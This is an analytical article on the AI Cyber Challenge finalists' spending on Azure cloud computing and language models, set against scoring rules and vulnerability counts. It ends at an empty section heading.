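# What the AI Cyber Challenge finalists spent on cloud computing and language models

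## The final round and what was counted

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition to build programs that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it from 2023 to 2025. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to bringing the results into use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed models, cloud credits and technical support. A semi-final in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven. Those seven entered a single scored round, which opened on 26 June 2025. DARPA announced the winners on 8 August at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas.

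Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on large language models, and what each one spent is now public. Calculating the cost per vulnerability also requires a count of vulnerabilities, but DARPA, the teams and later researchers have given different totals for the challenges, the flaws that the organisers planted, and the real flaws that the systems also found.

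### What a system had to do

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is a program that finds, proves and patches software vulnerabilities on its own. Each team installed its system on cloud servers before the round. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers cut off the teams' access to those servers when the round began. The systems then received challenges in batches and returned answers without human help for about 143 hours.

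Each challenge used one version of a real open-source program, called a challenge project, which all seven systems had to analyse within a fixed time. One was FreeRDP, which lets a user operate a distant computer and has about 453,000 lines of C code. These details come from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of the final so far. Its authors include members of the winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, so they had access to the full competition database but were not outsiders.

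FreeRDP appeared in three challenges. One was a delta scan, in which the organisers supplied the existing code and a change to it, in this case 373 lines across 10 files. The system had six hours to find vulnerabilities that the change had introduced or exposed, and a crash that already occurred in the old code scored nothing. In a full scan, the system had 12 hours to search the whole codebase, which for the network analyser Wireshark was 4.9 million lines.

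The FreeRDP change contained one synthetic vulnerability, a flaw the organisers had added on purpose. It was a heap-based buffer overflow, in which a program runs past the end of a block of memory it has reserved. Systems had to reach it through a harness, a small program that feeds input into one part of the software under test. FreeRDP came with seven harnesses in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source projects. For the competition, DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets some input crash the program through a harness, so a weakness that no harness could reach did not count, however serious.

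The traditional way to find such inputs is fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs until one makes it crash. All seven systems did this on many processors at once. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers against the vulnerable FreeRDP harness three times, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours each time, and never triggered the flaw, though at least one finalist had. Zhang and colleagues credit most of the systems' advantage over plain fuzzing to language models, which could read the changed code and work out what input would break it.

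A system could submit four kinds of answer. The first was a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that reproducibly triggers the flaw, sent with the name of the harness it goes through. For FreeRDP, this would be the exact bytes that cause the overflow. The organisers reran the input to check that the crash recurred.

A patch was a change to the source code that removed the flaw without changing the program's intended behaviour. The organisers tested each patch against every PoV for that vulnerability, including their own and those of all seven teams, and then ran functional tests. After the round, people also reviewed the patches. A system could submit a patch without a PoV of its own, so it could try to fix a flaw it had spotted in the code but could not trigger.

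During some challenges the organisers also sent out a report of a supposed flaw, written in SARIF, a standard format for the output of tools that inspect code without running it. The system had to judge whether the report was correct and give a written reason. This judgement was called the SARIF assessment. The organisers sent out thirteen reports in the round, and five were false. The report about FreeRDP was true.

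Finally, a system could submit a bundle, which linked any combination of PoV, patch and SARIF report for the same vulnerability. A complete FreeRDP bundle would give a maintainer an input that triggers the flaw, a patch that fixes it and a report that describes it.

### How answers became points

A PoV was worth 2 points, a patch 6 and a SARIF assessment 1. These values fell steadily over the life of a challenge, to half at the deadline, according to a time multiplier:

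τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

A FreeRDP patch was worth 6 points at the start, 4.5 after three hours and 3 after six. For SARIF assessments, time was counted from when the organisers sent the report.

A bundle earned half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus a bonus if it included the organisers' SARIF report. The bonus was 1 point if the report was linked with only a PoV, 2 with only a patch, and 3 with both. A bundle could earn at most 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points. If any link was wrong, the bundle's whole value became negative.

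A team could earn 16 points (2 + 6 + 1 + 7) for the FreeRDP flaw if it submitted every answer immediately, and 9.5 if it submitted them all at the last moment. A vulnerability without a SARIF report was worth at most 12 points, or 6 at the deadline. Two systems could therefore spend the same amount on the same repair and receive quite different scores.

DARPA then multiplied each challenge score by an accuracy multiplier:

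AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of a team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. The fourth power keeps the penalty negligible unless errors are frequent. A team with 90% accuracy lost 0.01% of its points, a team with 50% lost about 6%, and a team with 40% lost 13%. Extra PoVs for a vulnerability already proved did not lower accuracy, but surplus patches counted as inaccurate. The multiplier decided second place, which went to Trail of Bits, a security company from New York. Theori, a security company with researchers in the United States and South Korea, lost 16.3 points to the multiplier and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

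### The seven teams

Team Atlanta, the winner, drew its members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Trail of Bits, Theori and Lacrosse came from industry, and the other three teams were academic. The official scores below come from the award-day slides of Andrew Carney, DARPA's programme manager, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*.

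| Team | System | Final score | Vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities patched (scoring patches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.76 | 43 | 31 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.35 | 28 | 19 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 210.68 | 34 | 20 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.70 | 28 | 14 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.89 | 28 | 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.03 | 41 | 3 |
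| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.59 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are the number of counted submissions multiplied by the percentage that were accurate, using Zhang and colleagues' figures for each team. Theori, for instance, had 55 counted PoVs at 61.8% accuracy, which makes 34, and 63 counted patches at 31.7%, which makes 20. The results agree with what the teams have published. *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), gives the same number of finds for every team, and Trail of Bits (2025) reports 28 found and 19 patched for its own system.

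The column of finds counts accurate PoVs for both planted vulnerabilities and real-world ones that were already in the software, since both scored the same way. DARPA reported that every team found at least one real-world vulnerability. Lacrosse found only one vulnerability of any kind, so that one was almost certainly real-world. Kim and colleagues express each team's finds as a share of the planted vulnerabilities (43 of 70, or 61%, for Team Atlanta), which somewhat overstates how many of the planted ones each team found.

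The patch column can understate how many vulnerabilities were repaired, because it counts patches that scored, and one patch could repair several vulnerabilities at once. Shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, had the same overflow planted at five places in one large function, and some systems fixed all five together. Zhang and colleagues attribute 42-b3yond-6ug's low count, 3 patches against 41 finds, to a bug in the team's code for submitting patches.

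The teams' results in the table add up to 203 finds and 99 scoring patches. The number of distinct vulnerabilities is much smaller, because several systems often found the same one. Dividing spending by finds therefore gives a much lower cost per vulnerability than dividing it by distinct vulnerabilities.

### Which totals to use

Counts of the challenge projects differ. Carney gave 53, from 28 repositories (a repository is the store that holds one program's code). Zhang and colleagues analyse 48, from 24 repositories. They leave out five projects that came without a harness: FreeRTOS, jt808, lwIP, OpenSSL and sms4j. OpenSSL also appeared in another challenge with harnesses, so the five add only four repositories. DARPA treated the five as unscored research. Its rules gave them no separate budget, so any work a system did on them used the same money and could not earn points. 48 is the relevant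 number for costs per point or per scored result.

Kim and colleagues count 55 challenges, made up of 33 delta scans, 17 full scans and the five projects without harnesses. Zhang and colleagues list 32 delta scans and 16 full scans, and Kim and colleagues do not explain their two extra challenges. Their table also lists 30 repositories for the final, while their text gives 28, so the table may reflect the plan that the organisers had to announce 30 days ahead rather than the actual round. Zhang and colleagues' later count, which names every project, is safer.

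Zhang and colleagues write that eight of the 48 projects had no planted vulnerabilities, but their project-by-project list shows 12 (seven full scans and five delta scans). A system could use hours of computing on those 12 and would score only if it found a real-world vulnerability.

After the award ceremony, DARPA corrected the number of synthetic vulnerabilities from 70 to 63 in an editor's note to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), without giving a reason. The seven systems together had found 54 and patched 43, so the correction raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. Since the number found did not change, the seven vulnerabilities removed from the total were presumably ones that no system had found. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, with 40 in C and 23 in Java, and list each one. Reports from the day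 of the award, such as CyberScoop's, still give the old percentages.

The corrected announcement has two errors of its own. It has "63 challenges" where it should have 63 vulnerabilities, and it gives 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified". The systems patched 43 vulnerabilities, which is 68% of all 63 but 80% of the 54 they identified. None of this affects costs per vulnerability calculated from the 54 or the 43, because those counts never changed.

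The count of real-world vulnerabilities is less certain. In August 2025 DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java. In February 2026 Zhang and colleagues counted 25, ten in C and 15 in Java, and reported that the systems had patched 12 of them. Neither explains the difference. Carney's slides marked the August figures as provisional until the organisers had finished informing the software's maintainers, and Zhang and colleagues had the complete database, so 25 is probably the better number.

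The count is also generous. Of the 15 Java finds, 14 involve inputs that make a program run out of memory or exhaust its call stack, the space it uses to keep track of nested function calls. Four of the ten C finds are integer overflows, where the result of a calculation exceeds the largest number its variable can hold. All of these met the competition's definition because each caused a crash through a harness, but a maintainer might well file many of them as ordinary bugs.

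## What the teams were given to spend

The cost per vulnerability also depends on which spending is counted. Each finalist could spend up to $135,000 in the final. The seven together spent $359,000, or about $51,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The limit and the total cover only the six days of the scored round. They exclude the larger allowances the teams had for building and testing their systems over most of the previous year, as well as staff time.

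### The budget for each round

The organisers held three unscored exhibition rounds before the final so teams could test their systems under competition conditions. Each round had its own budget, with one limit for Azure and another for commercial large language models (LLMs). Kim and colleagues list the amounts.

| Round | Opened (2025) | LLM budget | Azure budget | Total | Challenges | Total per challenge |
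|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition 1 | 1 April | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 2 | $15,000 |
| Exhibition 2 | 6 May | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 15 | $2,000 |
| Exhibition 3 | 5 June | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | 30 | about $2,700 |
| Final | 26 June | $50,000 | $85,000 | $135,000 | 53 | about $2,500 |

The last column is the total budget divided by the number of challenges. For the final, it uses DARPA's count of 53 because the same budget also covered the five unscored challenges. The exhibition counts are less certain. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) reports 18 challenges in the second round and 26 in the third, which would make the budgets about $1,700 and $3,100 per challenge.

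The final's budget was four and a half times that of the second exhibition round, but it covered many more challenges, so the budget per challenge rose by only about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues describe the final's budgets as "hundreds of dollars per challenge", which fits the LLM budget alone (about $940 per challenge) but not the LLM and cloud budgets combined.

Teams had much less to work with in the semi-final of August 2024. Each system had four hours per challenge, three mid-sized machines and $100 of model credits, according to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024). One of the five challenges was the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Model companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Theori calculated that reading the kernel's code once with the cheapest model available, at $0.25 per million tokens, would cost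 about $130. Systems therefore had to select which parts of the code to send to a model.

For language models alone, the final allowed about nine times as much per challenge as the semi-final. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (April 2025) compares "$1,000 or more" per challenge with the semi-final's $100, but the larger figure includes cloud computing and the smaller one does not. *Two-year Recap*, by lkmidas (2025), a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, calls the semi-final budgets "hundreds of times lower", which is true only of whole rounds. The final's $135,000 was 270 times the semi-final's $500 (five challenges at $100 each), but the $500 excludes the semi-final's machines, which the organisers provided without publishing a price.

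Theori says the limits were tight because a method that needs unlimited computing may not scale to the amount of software people write, and because teams with their own machines would have had an unfair advantage. For the final, the organisers had fewer teams to manage and could let each one run its own cloud servers. The larger budgets are a poor guide to what the work needed because, according to Zhang and colleagues, they ensured that a lack of resources would not limit what teams could try.

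In the first exhibition round, Trail of Bits spent only about $1,000 of the $30,000 available, or about 3%. Its system, Buttercup, found and patched a vulnerability in each of the two challenges, at about $500 per challenge. Both were delta scans with 48 hours each, so this spending is a poor guide to the cost of harder challenges. In the second round, Buttercup failed after three challenges because of a problem with the length of file names. Trail of Bits did not publish its spending for that round, but the figure would have been low because of the failure.

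### The spending rules

Under DARPA's published rules for the final, the organisers gave each team a separate Azure subscription for the round and paid the bill. Every cost in that subscription, including storage and networking, counted against the team's Azure budget. Teams could use language models they had trained themselves, but had to run them on Azure. Team Atlanta did this for part of its patching, so the cost of running that model is included in its Azure spending, not its LLM spending.

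For commercial models, the organisers supplied the access keys and charged each call at the provider's public list price. They calculated each team's use from telemetry, the usage records that its system sent them during the round. The rules mention no other basis for the LLM figure, so if a system failed to report a call, its cost could have gone uncounted unless the organisers also checked the providers' bills. Kim and colleagues found that some of Team Atlanta's logs had been cut short, and Zhang and colleagues note that teams chose which telemetry to upload. Neither group reports that this affected the spending totals, but it makes LLM spend less certain than cloud spend.

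The systems had restricted internet access and could use outside computing power only with the organisers' approval, so almost all their running costs came out of the two budgets.

If a team exceeded either its Azure budget or its language model budget, even with money left in the other, none of its later submissions counted towards its score. The teams were locked out of their systems, so no one could step in to slow the spending.

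Scoring did not take spending into account, however, and DARPA had only considered unscored recognition for efficient use of resources. The top three scores would earn $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. A team's best plan was therefore to spend whatever might earn more points, while keeping enough in reserve that an error in its own accounting would not take it over the limit.

Spending too fast was a much worse mistake than spending too slowly. A system that spent 25% too fast would run out of money after 80% of the round and score nothing for the last 28 hours or so. One that spent 20% too slowly could still score until the end, and would lose only the points it might have earned by spending the last fifth of its budget. So even a team that valued points alone would aim to finish somewhat under budget.

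Team Atlanta designed its system, Atlantis, with the goal of using both budgets in full. Atlantis sent all calls to commercial models through a single program that tracked their cost, and each part of the system had a key with its own spending limit. According to Kim and colleagues, Atlantis set the budget for each new challenge by dividing the remaining money by the number of challenges still to come, so any money left over from one challenge went to later ones.

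The team set aside $500 of its LLM budget for judging SARIF reports. It gave a quarter of the rest to patching and three quarters to finding vulnerabilities. Kim and colleagues count 55 challenges, so the remaining budget comes to $900 per challenge, including $225 for patching.

Team Atlanta reserved 20% of its Azure budget, or $17,000, for services that all the challenges shared, such as monitoring and storage. It assumed the round would last ten days, but it lasted about six. If those costs ran at an even rate and the estimate was otherwise right, about $6,900 of the reserve would have been left over.

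The number of challenges could have a similar effect. lkmidas gives 60 tasks for the final, while DARPA counts 53. If only 53 arrived, a system that budgeted an equal share of its money for each of 60 tasks would have finished with 12% unspent.

Zhang and colleagues found that no team used up either budget, so no team lost points under the rule on late submissions. Teams underspent partly out of caution, but Shellphish later reported that it had configured its LLM budget incorrectly, and some systems broke down partway through the round. Low spending in the final can therefore mean a cheap method, a large reserve or a system that was not working properly.

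### Credits for development

The teams also had credits for building and testing their systems in the year before the final. DARPA gave each team $100,000 in Azure credits, separate from the round budgets. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, which DARPA (2025) announced as $50,000 per team. According to Kim and colleagues, a team could exceed its model credits if it paid the difference.

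| Allowance per team | LLMs | Azure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $150,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Three exhibition rounds | $50,000 | $90,000 | $140,000 |
| Total before the final | $200,000 | $190,000 | $390,000 |
| Final | $50,000 | $85,000 | $135,000 |

Before the scored round began, each team thus had about $390,000 to use. That is nearly three times the budget for the final and more than seven times what the average team spent in the final. The figure excludes some smaller credits that the companies gave for the semi-final.

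These are allowances, so adding $390,000 to what a team spent in the final would not give the cost of its system. Trail of Bits used only a thirtieth of its budget in the first exhibition round. Other teams may have used up their development credits and paid for more. None of the seven appears to have published a dollar total for what it spent on development.

The teams' published accounts suggest that they tested their systems a great deal. According to *Atlantis Infrastructure*, Team Atlanta ran four full rehearsals of its own in addition to the three exhibition rounds, using more than 50 practice challenges. 42-b3yond-6ug collected about 80 known bugs from 40 projects and tested its system on them throughout development. lkmidas recalls that when the organisers changed the rules or the software that connected the systems to the competition, the team often needed a day or two to repair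 its own system, which used up part of its testing budget.

Shellphish has come closest to disclosing its use of models in development. Its members used more than 10 billion OpenAI tokens over the two years of the competition, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*. That total does not translate into a useful dollar figure, because prices vary so much between models and between input and output tokens. In the final, teams spent an average of about $0.60 to $24 per million tokens, calculated from Kim and colleagues' figures. At those rates, 10 billion tokens would have cost between $6,000 and $240,000.

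### Prize money and staff

Each finalist also received $2 million for getting through the semi-final, which Trail of Bits says was for refining the systems over the following year. This is about 15 times the budget for the final, but it was prize money, and the teams do not appear to have published how they spent it. Some teams also had earlier funding. Trail of Bits had already won $1 million from DARPA, while Theori chose not to apply for funding at the start because it knew too little about the competition to write a proposal it believed in.

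Much of the cost of development was probably people's time. lkmidas writes that 42-b3yond-6ug had about 15 members working full-time on its system for the final and hired a few professional programmers. If 15 people worked for the ten months between the semi-final and the final, they did 12.5 years of work in total. At an assumed $60,000 per year, a modest figure chosen because many of the team were students, their labour would have cost $750,000, more than five times the most the team could have spent in the final.

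Other teams differed widely in size. Theori assigned two employees to its semi-final entry. Trail of Bits names 14 people who worked on Buttercup over the two years, and Team Atlanta's technical report has 46 authors, though neither list shows how many hours each person worked.

Whether these costs belong in the price of a vulnerability depends on who is paying. An organisation building such a system from nothing would have to pay for development, and spending in the final would be a small part of its bill. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, so a later user could run one without paying to develop it. That user would still have to adapt it, since the teams built their systems for large Azure clusters and the competition's own software. DARPA and ARPA-H offered each team a further $200,000 after the final to integrate its system into critical software.

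## What each team spent on cloud and models

Team Atlanta spent $103,300 in the final and Lacrosse spent $7,800. The average was about $51,000, but four of the seven teams spent less than $40,000. Zhang and colleagues give the fullest breakdown, listing what each team spent on Azure and on LLMs, with LLM spending split by the company that supplied the model.

The dollar amounts below are in thousands. The last two columns compare them with the limits of $85,000 for Azure and $50,000 for LLMs.

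| Team | Azure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All LLMs | Total | Azure budget used | LLM budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 73.9 | 6.6 | 20.0 | 2.8 | 29.4 | 103.3 | 87% | 59% |
| Trail of Bits | 18.5 | 0.6 | 20.6 | – | 21.1 | 39.6 | 22% | 42% |
| Theori | 20.3 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 31.8 | 24% | 23% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 63.2 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 12.2 | 75.4 | 74% | 24% |
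| Shellphish | 54.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 | – | 2.9 | 57.8 | 65% | 6% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 38.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | – | 1.1 | 39.8 | 46% | 2% |
| Lacrosse | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 0.6 | 7.8 | 8% | 1% |
| All seven | 276.6 | 19.7 | 54.8 | 4.6 | 78.8 | 355.5 | 46% | 23% |

The bottom row totals each column separately, so some of its figures differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding. Team Atlanta also spent less than $100 on a model from xAI.

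Azure accounted for 78% of the spending because every system ran fuzzers on many processors for hours at a time, and several repeatedly rebuilt large programs to test patches. Trail of Bits was the only team that spent more on models than on cloud computing.

Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their LLM budget. 42-b3yond-6ug planned to use little of its budget and used 2%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team built its search for vulnerabilities around conventional fuzzing and program analysis, and used language models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs for the fuzzers. Shellphish designed its system to rely on models much more heavily but used only 6%, partly because of the error in its budget settings. Together, the seven teams left about $590,000 of the $945,000 available unspent.

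### Comparison with DARPA's totals

Carney gave totals of $359,000 for all spending and $82,000 for LLMs, which leaves $277,000 for Azure. The teams' Azure figures add up to $276,600, which matches to the nearest thousand. Their LLM figures add up to $78,800, which is $3,200 less than Carney's total.

Rounding could explain at most about $850 of that difference. The rest must be either charges that DARPA counted but did not assign to any team, or a mistake in one of the totals. The organisers may, for instance, have used the same accounts to test the connections to the models, but no source explains the gap. The team figures have not changed since 2025, when Trail of Bits published the same LLM amounts for all seven teams. The gap is 1% of all spending, so it hardly affects calculations that use the overall total, but it is 4% of LLM spending.

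Trail of Bits' published table also has a small arithmetic error. It lists $631 for Lacrosse's models and $7,100 for its cloud computing, which add up to about $7,700, but it gives the total as $7,200. Zhang and colleagues' total of $7,800 is probably better, because the $7,100 is rounded. Trail of Bits also used the wrong total to calculate Lacrosse's cost per point, so that figure is too low.

### Which companies' models the teams paid for

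The seven teams spent 69% of their LLM money on Anthropic's models, 25% on OpenAI's and 6% on Google's. Most of Anthropic's lead came from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, which together spent $40,600 on its models, about three quarters of the seven-team total for Anthropic. The other five teams divided their money much more evenly, spending $14,200 on Anthropic models and $12,500 on OpenAI models.

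Trail of Bits spent 98% of its LLM money on Anthropic models, nearly all of it on Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues report that the team avoided the most expensive reasoning models. It believed a mid-priced model would be good enough if Buttercup first broke each problem into small, well-defined tasks.

In DARPA's account of model use, Carney listed the "top 3 LLMs used" by each team. Team Atlanta's were o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3, all from OpenAI, even though the team spent 68% of its LLM money on Anthropic models and only 22% on OpenAI's. Team Atlanta explained after the competition that the organisers had ranked models by the number of requests rather than by their cost.

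The two rankings can differ greatly because model prices varied widely. In mid-2025, OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens (the text sent to the model) for o4-mini and $4.40 per million output tokens (the text the model wrote). Anthropic charged $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4, its most expensive model at the time. A system could send ten requests to o4-mini for every one it sent to Opus, all of the same length, and still spend more on Opus.

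Other teams' lists are misleading in the same way. Carney listed an OpenAI model first for five of the seven teams, but only Theori and Lacrosse spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. For example, 42-b3yond-6ug's list begins with GPT-4.1, but about two thirds of the little it spent on LLMs went to Anthropic.

Kim and colleagues seem to have relied on these lists when they compared the top two teams. They write that Trail of Bits used cheaper and less powerful models (they name Claude Sonnet 4 first) and that Team Atlanta used more powerful ones (they name o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3). But Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher list price than any of those three.

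Team Atlanta paid about $6.20 per million tokens, compared with $3.20 for Trail of Bits, based on Zhang and colleagues' token counts. One reason is that Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, received about one output token for every six input tokens, while Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, received one for every 32. Output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, so Team Atlanta would have paid more per token even if both teams had used the same model.

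Team Atlanta is also the only finalist whose planned and actual spending with each company are both public. Kim and colleagues give the plan, which the team based on its practice rounds.

| Company | Planned | Share of plan | Spent | Share of spending | Part of allocation used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $20,052 | 40% | $6,600 | 22% | 33% |
| Anthropic | $21,933 | 44% | $20,000 | 68% | 91% |
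| Google | $7,940 | 16% | $2,800 | 10% | 35% |
| xAI | $75 | 0.2% | under $100 | under 1% | – |
| Total | $50,000 | 100% | $29,400 | 100% | 59% |

The team spent close to what it had planned for Anthropic, but only about a third of what it had budgeted for each of OpenAI and Google. About $13,500 of the $20,600 it left unspent had been budgeted for OpenAI models.

Patching alone cannot explain this. The team expected to spend 60% of the patching budget on Anthropic models, a larger share than for any other part of Atlantis, but that budget was only $12,375. Even if the team had spent all of it on Anthropic models, along with the full $500 for the SARIF part, it would still have spent at least $7,000 more on them for the parts that searched for vulnerabilities.

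Kim and colleagues say that Anthropic's usual limit of 200,000 input tokens a minute per customer was too low for the competition. The organisers negotiated higher limits, including 1.5 million input tokens a minute for Claude Sonnet 4. Buttercup sent that model about 5.9 billion input tokens, which would have taken more than 490 hours at the usual limit, over three times the length of the round.

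### How many queries and tokens

Carney reported 1.9 million LLM queries for the seven teams together. Kim and colleagues' counts for each team add up to 2.03 million. The top five teams account for 1.92 million of these, so Carney's total may have left out the other two, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, though neither source confirms this.

Token counts differ far more. Kim and colleagues published one set in September 2025, and Zhang and colleagues published another, broken down by model, in February 2026. Both include input and output tokens. The table below gives each team's total from each source, with the February figures summed across models.

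| Team | Queries | Tokens, September 2025 (billions) | Tokens, February 2026 (billions) | September divided by February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 696,500 | 4.73 | 4.70 | 1.0 |
| Trail of Bits | 613,900 | 13.23 | 6.65 | 2.0 |
| Theori | 187,600 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 122,900 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Shellphish | 301,000 | 4.90 | 2.44 | 2.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 37,500 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
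| Lacrosse | 70,700 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| All seven | 2,030,100 | 25.99 | 15.47 | 1.7 |

The two counts agree for Team Atlanta and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. For Trail of Bits and Shellphish, the September count is almost exactly twice the February one. A likely reason is that these two systems recorded each call twice and Zhang and colleagues removed the duplicates. Neither source discusses the difference, although the two share several authors.

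If the systems did record each call twice, the query counts for these two teams are also doubled, and the true total is closer to 1.6 million than 2 million. The average query would then have cost about five cents instead of four.

### Checking LLM spend against the tokens

Multiplying a team's tokens by the public price of the model should give roughly what the team spent, so the token counts offer a way to check LLM spend. Buttercup is the easiest system to test because it used one model for almost everything. Zhang and colleagues show about 6.1 billion tokens for its use of Claude Sonnet 4, with 30.8 input tokens for each output token. That makes 5.91 billion tokens of input and 0.19 billion of output. Anthropic's list price was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens:

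5,908 × $3 + 192 × $15 ≈ $17,700 + $2,900 = $20,600

This matches, to the nearest hundred dollars, what Zhang and colleagues report that Trail of Bits spent on Anthropic models. The match is partly luck, because 6.1 billion is a rounded count and the calculation could be off by about $170 in either direction. Still, the September count would give a cost about twice as high, which strongly suggests that the February count is the right one for Buttercup.

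The same method works for Buttercup's OpenAI models. Buttercup used 172 million tokens of GPT-4.1 and 377 million of the much cheaper GPT-4.1 mini. At list prices, these cost about $400 and $150, or $550 in total. The reported figure, rounded to the nearest hundred, is $600.

Neither calculation includes a discount for cached input. AI agents often send the same text repeatedly during a long task, and the model company can store the processed text and charge less for reading it again. In mid-2025, Anthropic charged a tenth of its normal input price for these repeat reads. Buttercup's spending matches the full price, so either it made little use of the discount or the organisers did not count it.

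Shellphish's spending supports the first explanation. Its system, Artiphishell, used about 1.9 billion tokens of Claude Sonnet 4, with 59 input tokens for each output token. These would have cost about $6,100 at full price, but Shellphish's reported spending on all Anthropic models was only $2,600. Duplicate records that Zhang and colleagues missed would not fully explain the difference, because even if every record had been counted twice, the full-price cost would still have been about $3,050.

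Caching discounts could explain the difference. If Artiphishell had read about 70% or more of its input from the cache, its cost would have fallen to roughly the reported amount. The organisers therefore probably counted these discounts, and Buttercup probably made little use of them. This is an inference from two teams, as no source reports how much of its input either system read from a cache.

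Caching affects how well Buttercup's spending predicts the cost of running it again. If 70% of Buttercup's Claude input had also come from the cache, its Anthropic bill would have been about half as large at the same mid-2025 prices. It is unclear whether its prompts repeated enough text to make this possible.

### Gaps in the usage records

Zhang and colleagues warn that their token data are incomplete and give only a lower bound. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain spent money on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the records contain tokens for only two models, so usage from at least one company must be missing. The least the team spent with any of the three was $1,600. The September count has the same total for this team, so it has the same gap.

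Theori's records also look incomplete. The team spent $8,200 on OpenAI models, but even the larger September count includes only 2.2 billion tokens for Theori across all companies. At the price of GPT-4o, the most expensive OpenAI model in Zhang and colleagues' data, all of those tokens would have cost about $6,350. The organisers could have calculated a higher figure from the same tokens if they had used an old price for o3, which OpenAI had cut by 80% about two weeks before the round. Otherwise, Theori must have used tokens that appear in neither count.

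These gaps make the token counts less reliable, but the LLM spending figures seem more complete. Under the competition rules, the organisers were to calculate each team's LLM spend from its telemetry. For All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, at least, the spending figure includes calls that are missing from the records behind the token counts. The organisers must therefore have had fuller records or used the model companies' bills, which they could have obtained because they had issued the access keys.

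Average prices per token are less reliable for the same reason. Kim and colleagues' counts give about $0.60 per million tokens for Shellphish, the lowest of the seven teams, and $24 for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, the highest. With the February count, Shellphish's average doubles to $1.20. The $24 average is too high because it includes the cost of calls whose tokens are missing, but heavy use of an expensive model such as Claude Opus 4 could still explain much of it.

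Shellphish's counts may be among the more complete, since Carney gave the team a "Best Telemetry" award for how well it reported the activity of its models and system. Missing records would not explain its low Anthropic spending, because any extra tokens would widen the gap between the full price and the team's reported spending.

### Where the figures come from

All the spending figures appear to come from the organisers. DARPA published the totals, and two competing teams, Trail of Bits and Team Atlanta, then published figures for all seven teams. Zhang and colleagues include organiser staff and members of three finalist teams (Team Atlanta, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse).

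The published team figures agree, apart from rounding and the error in Lacrosse's total. They probably all come from the same records, so their agreement shows only that people copied the records correctly. The calculation for Buttercup is a better test because it starts from token counts and public prices, though the token counts also come from telemetry that the organisers collected. The Azure figures, which account for most of the money, have no similar check.

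The telemetry does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot yet take the analysis much further. In August 2025, DARPA promised to release it "in the coming weeks". Carney's slides gave October as the date, provided the organisers had first told software maintainers about the real vulnerabilities. In late October, *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a blog post about the challenges based on the file-transfer program curl, described a website with partial information about all the final's challenges.

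In the 2026 USENIX Security version of their study, Zhang and colleagues wrote that DARPA had not yet officially released the competition data. At the end of August 2026, AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* included the seven teams' systems, the software that had connected them to the competition, a tool for viewing the challenges, and the program the organisers used to calculate scores from their event logs. It did not list the telemetry or the logs.

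## How the money became parallel machines and agents

Azure charged the teams for machines by the hour, and the model companies charged them by the token. Descriptions of the seven systems mostly give other figures, such as numbers of nodes, threads and agents. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison of the teams published just before the results, reports "thousands of concurrent agents" for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and 300 to 500 for Lacrosse. Trail of Bits took these numbers from podcast interviews and had not seen its rivals' code. The two counts also cover different kinds of agents, since FuzzingBrain's were programs that worked with a language model and Lacrosse's ran fuzzers.

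### Cores, nodes and agents

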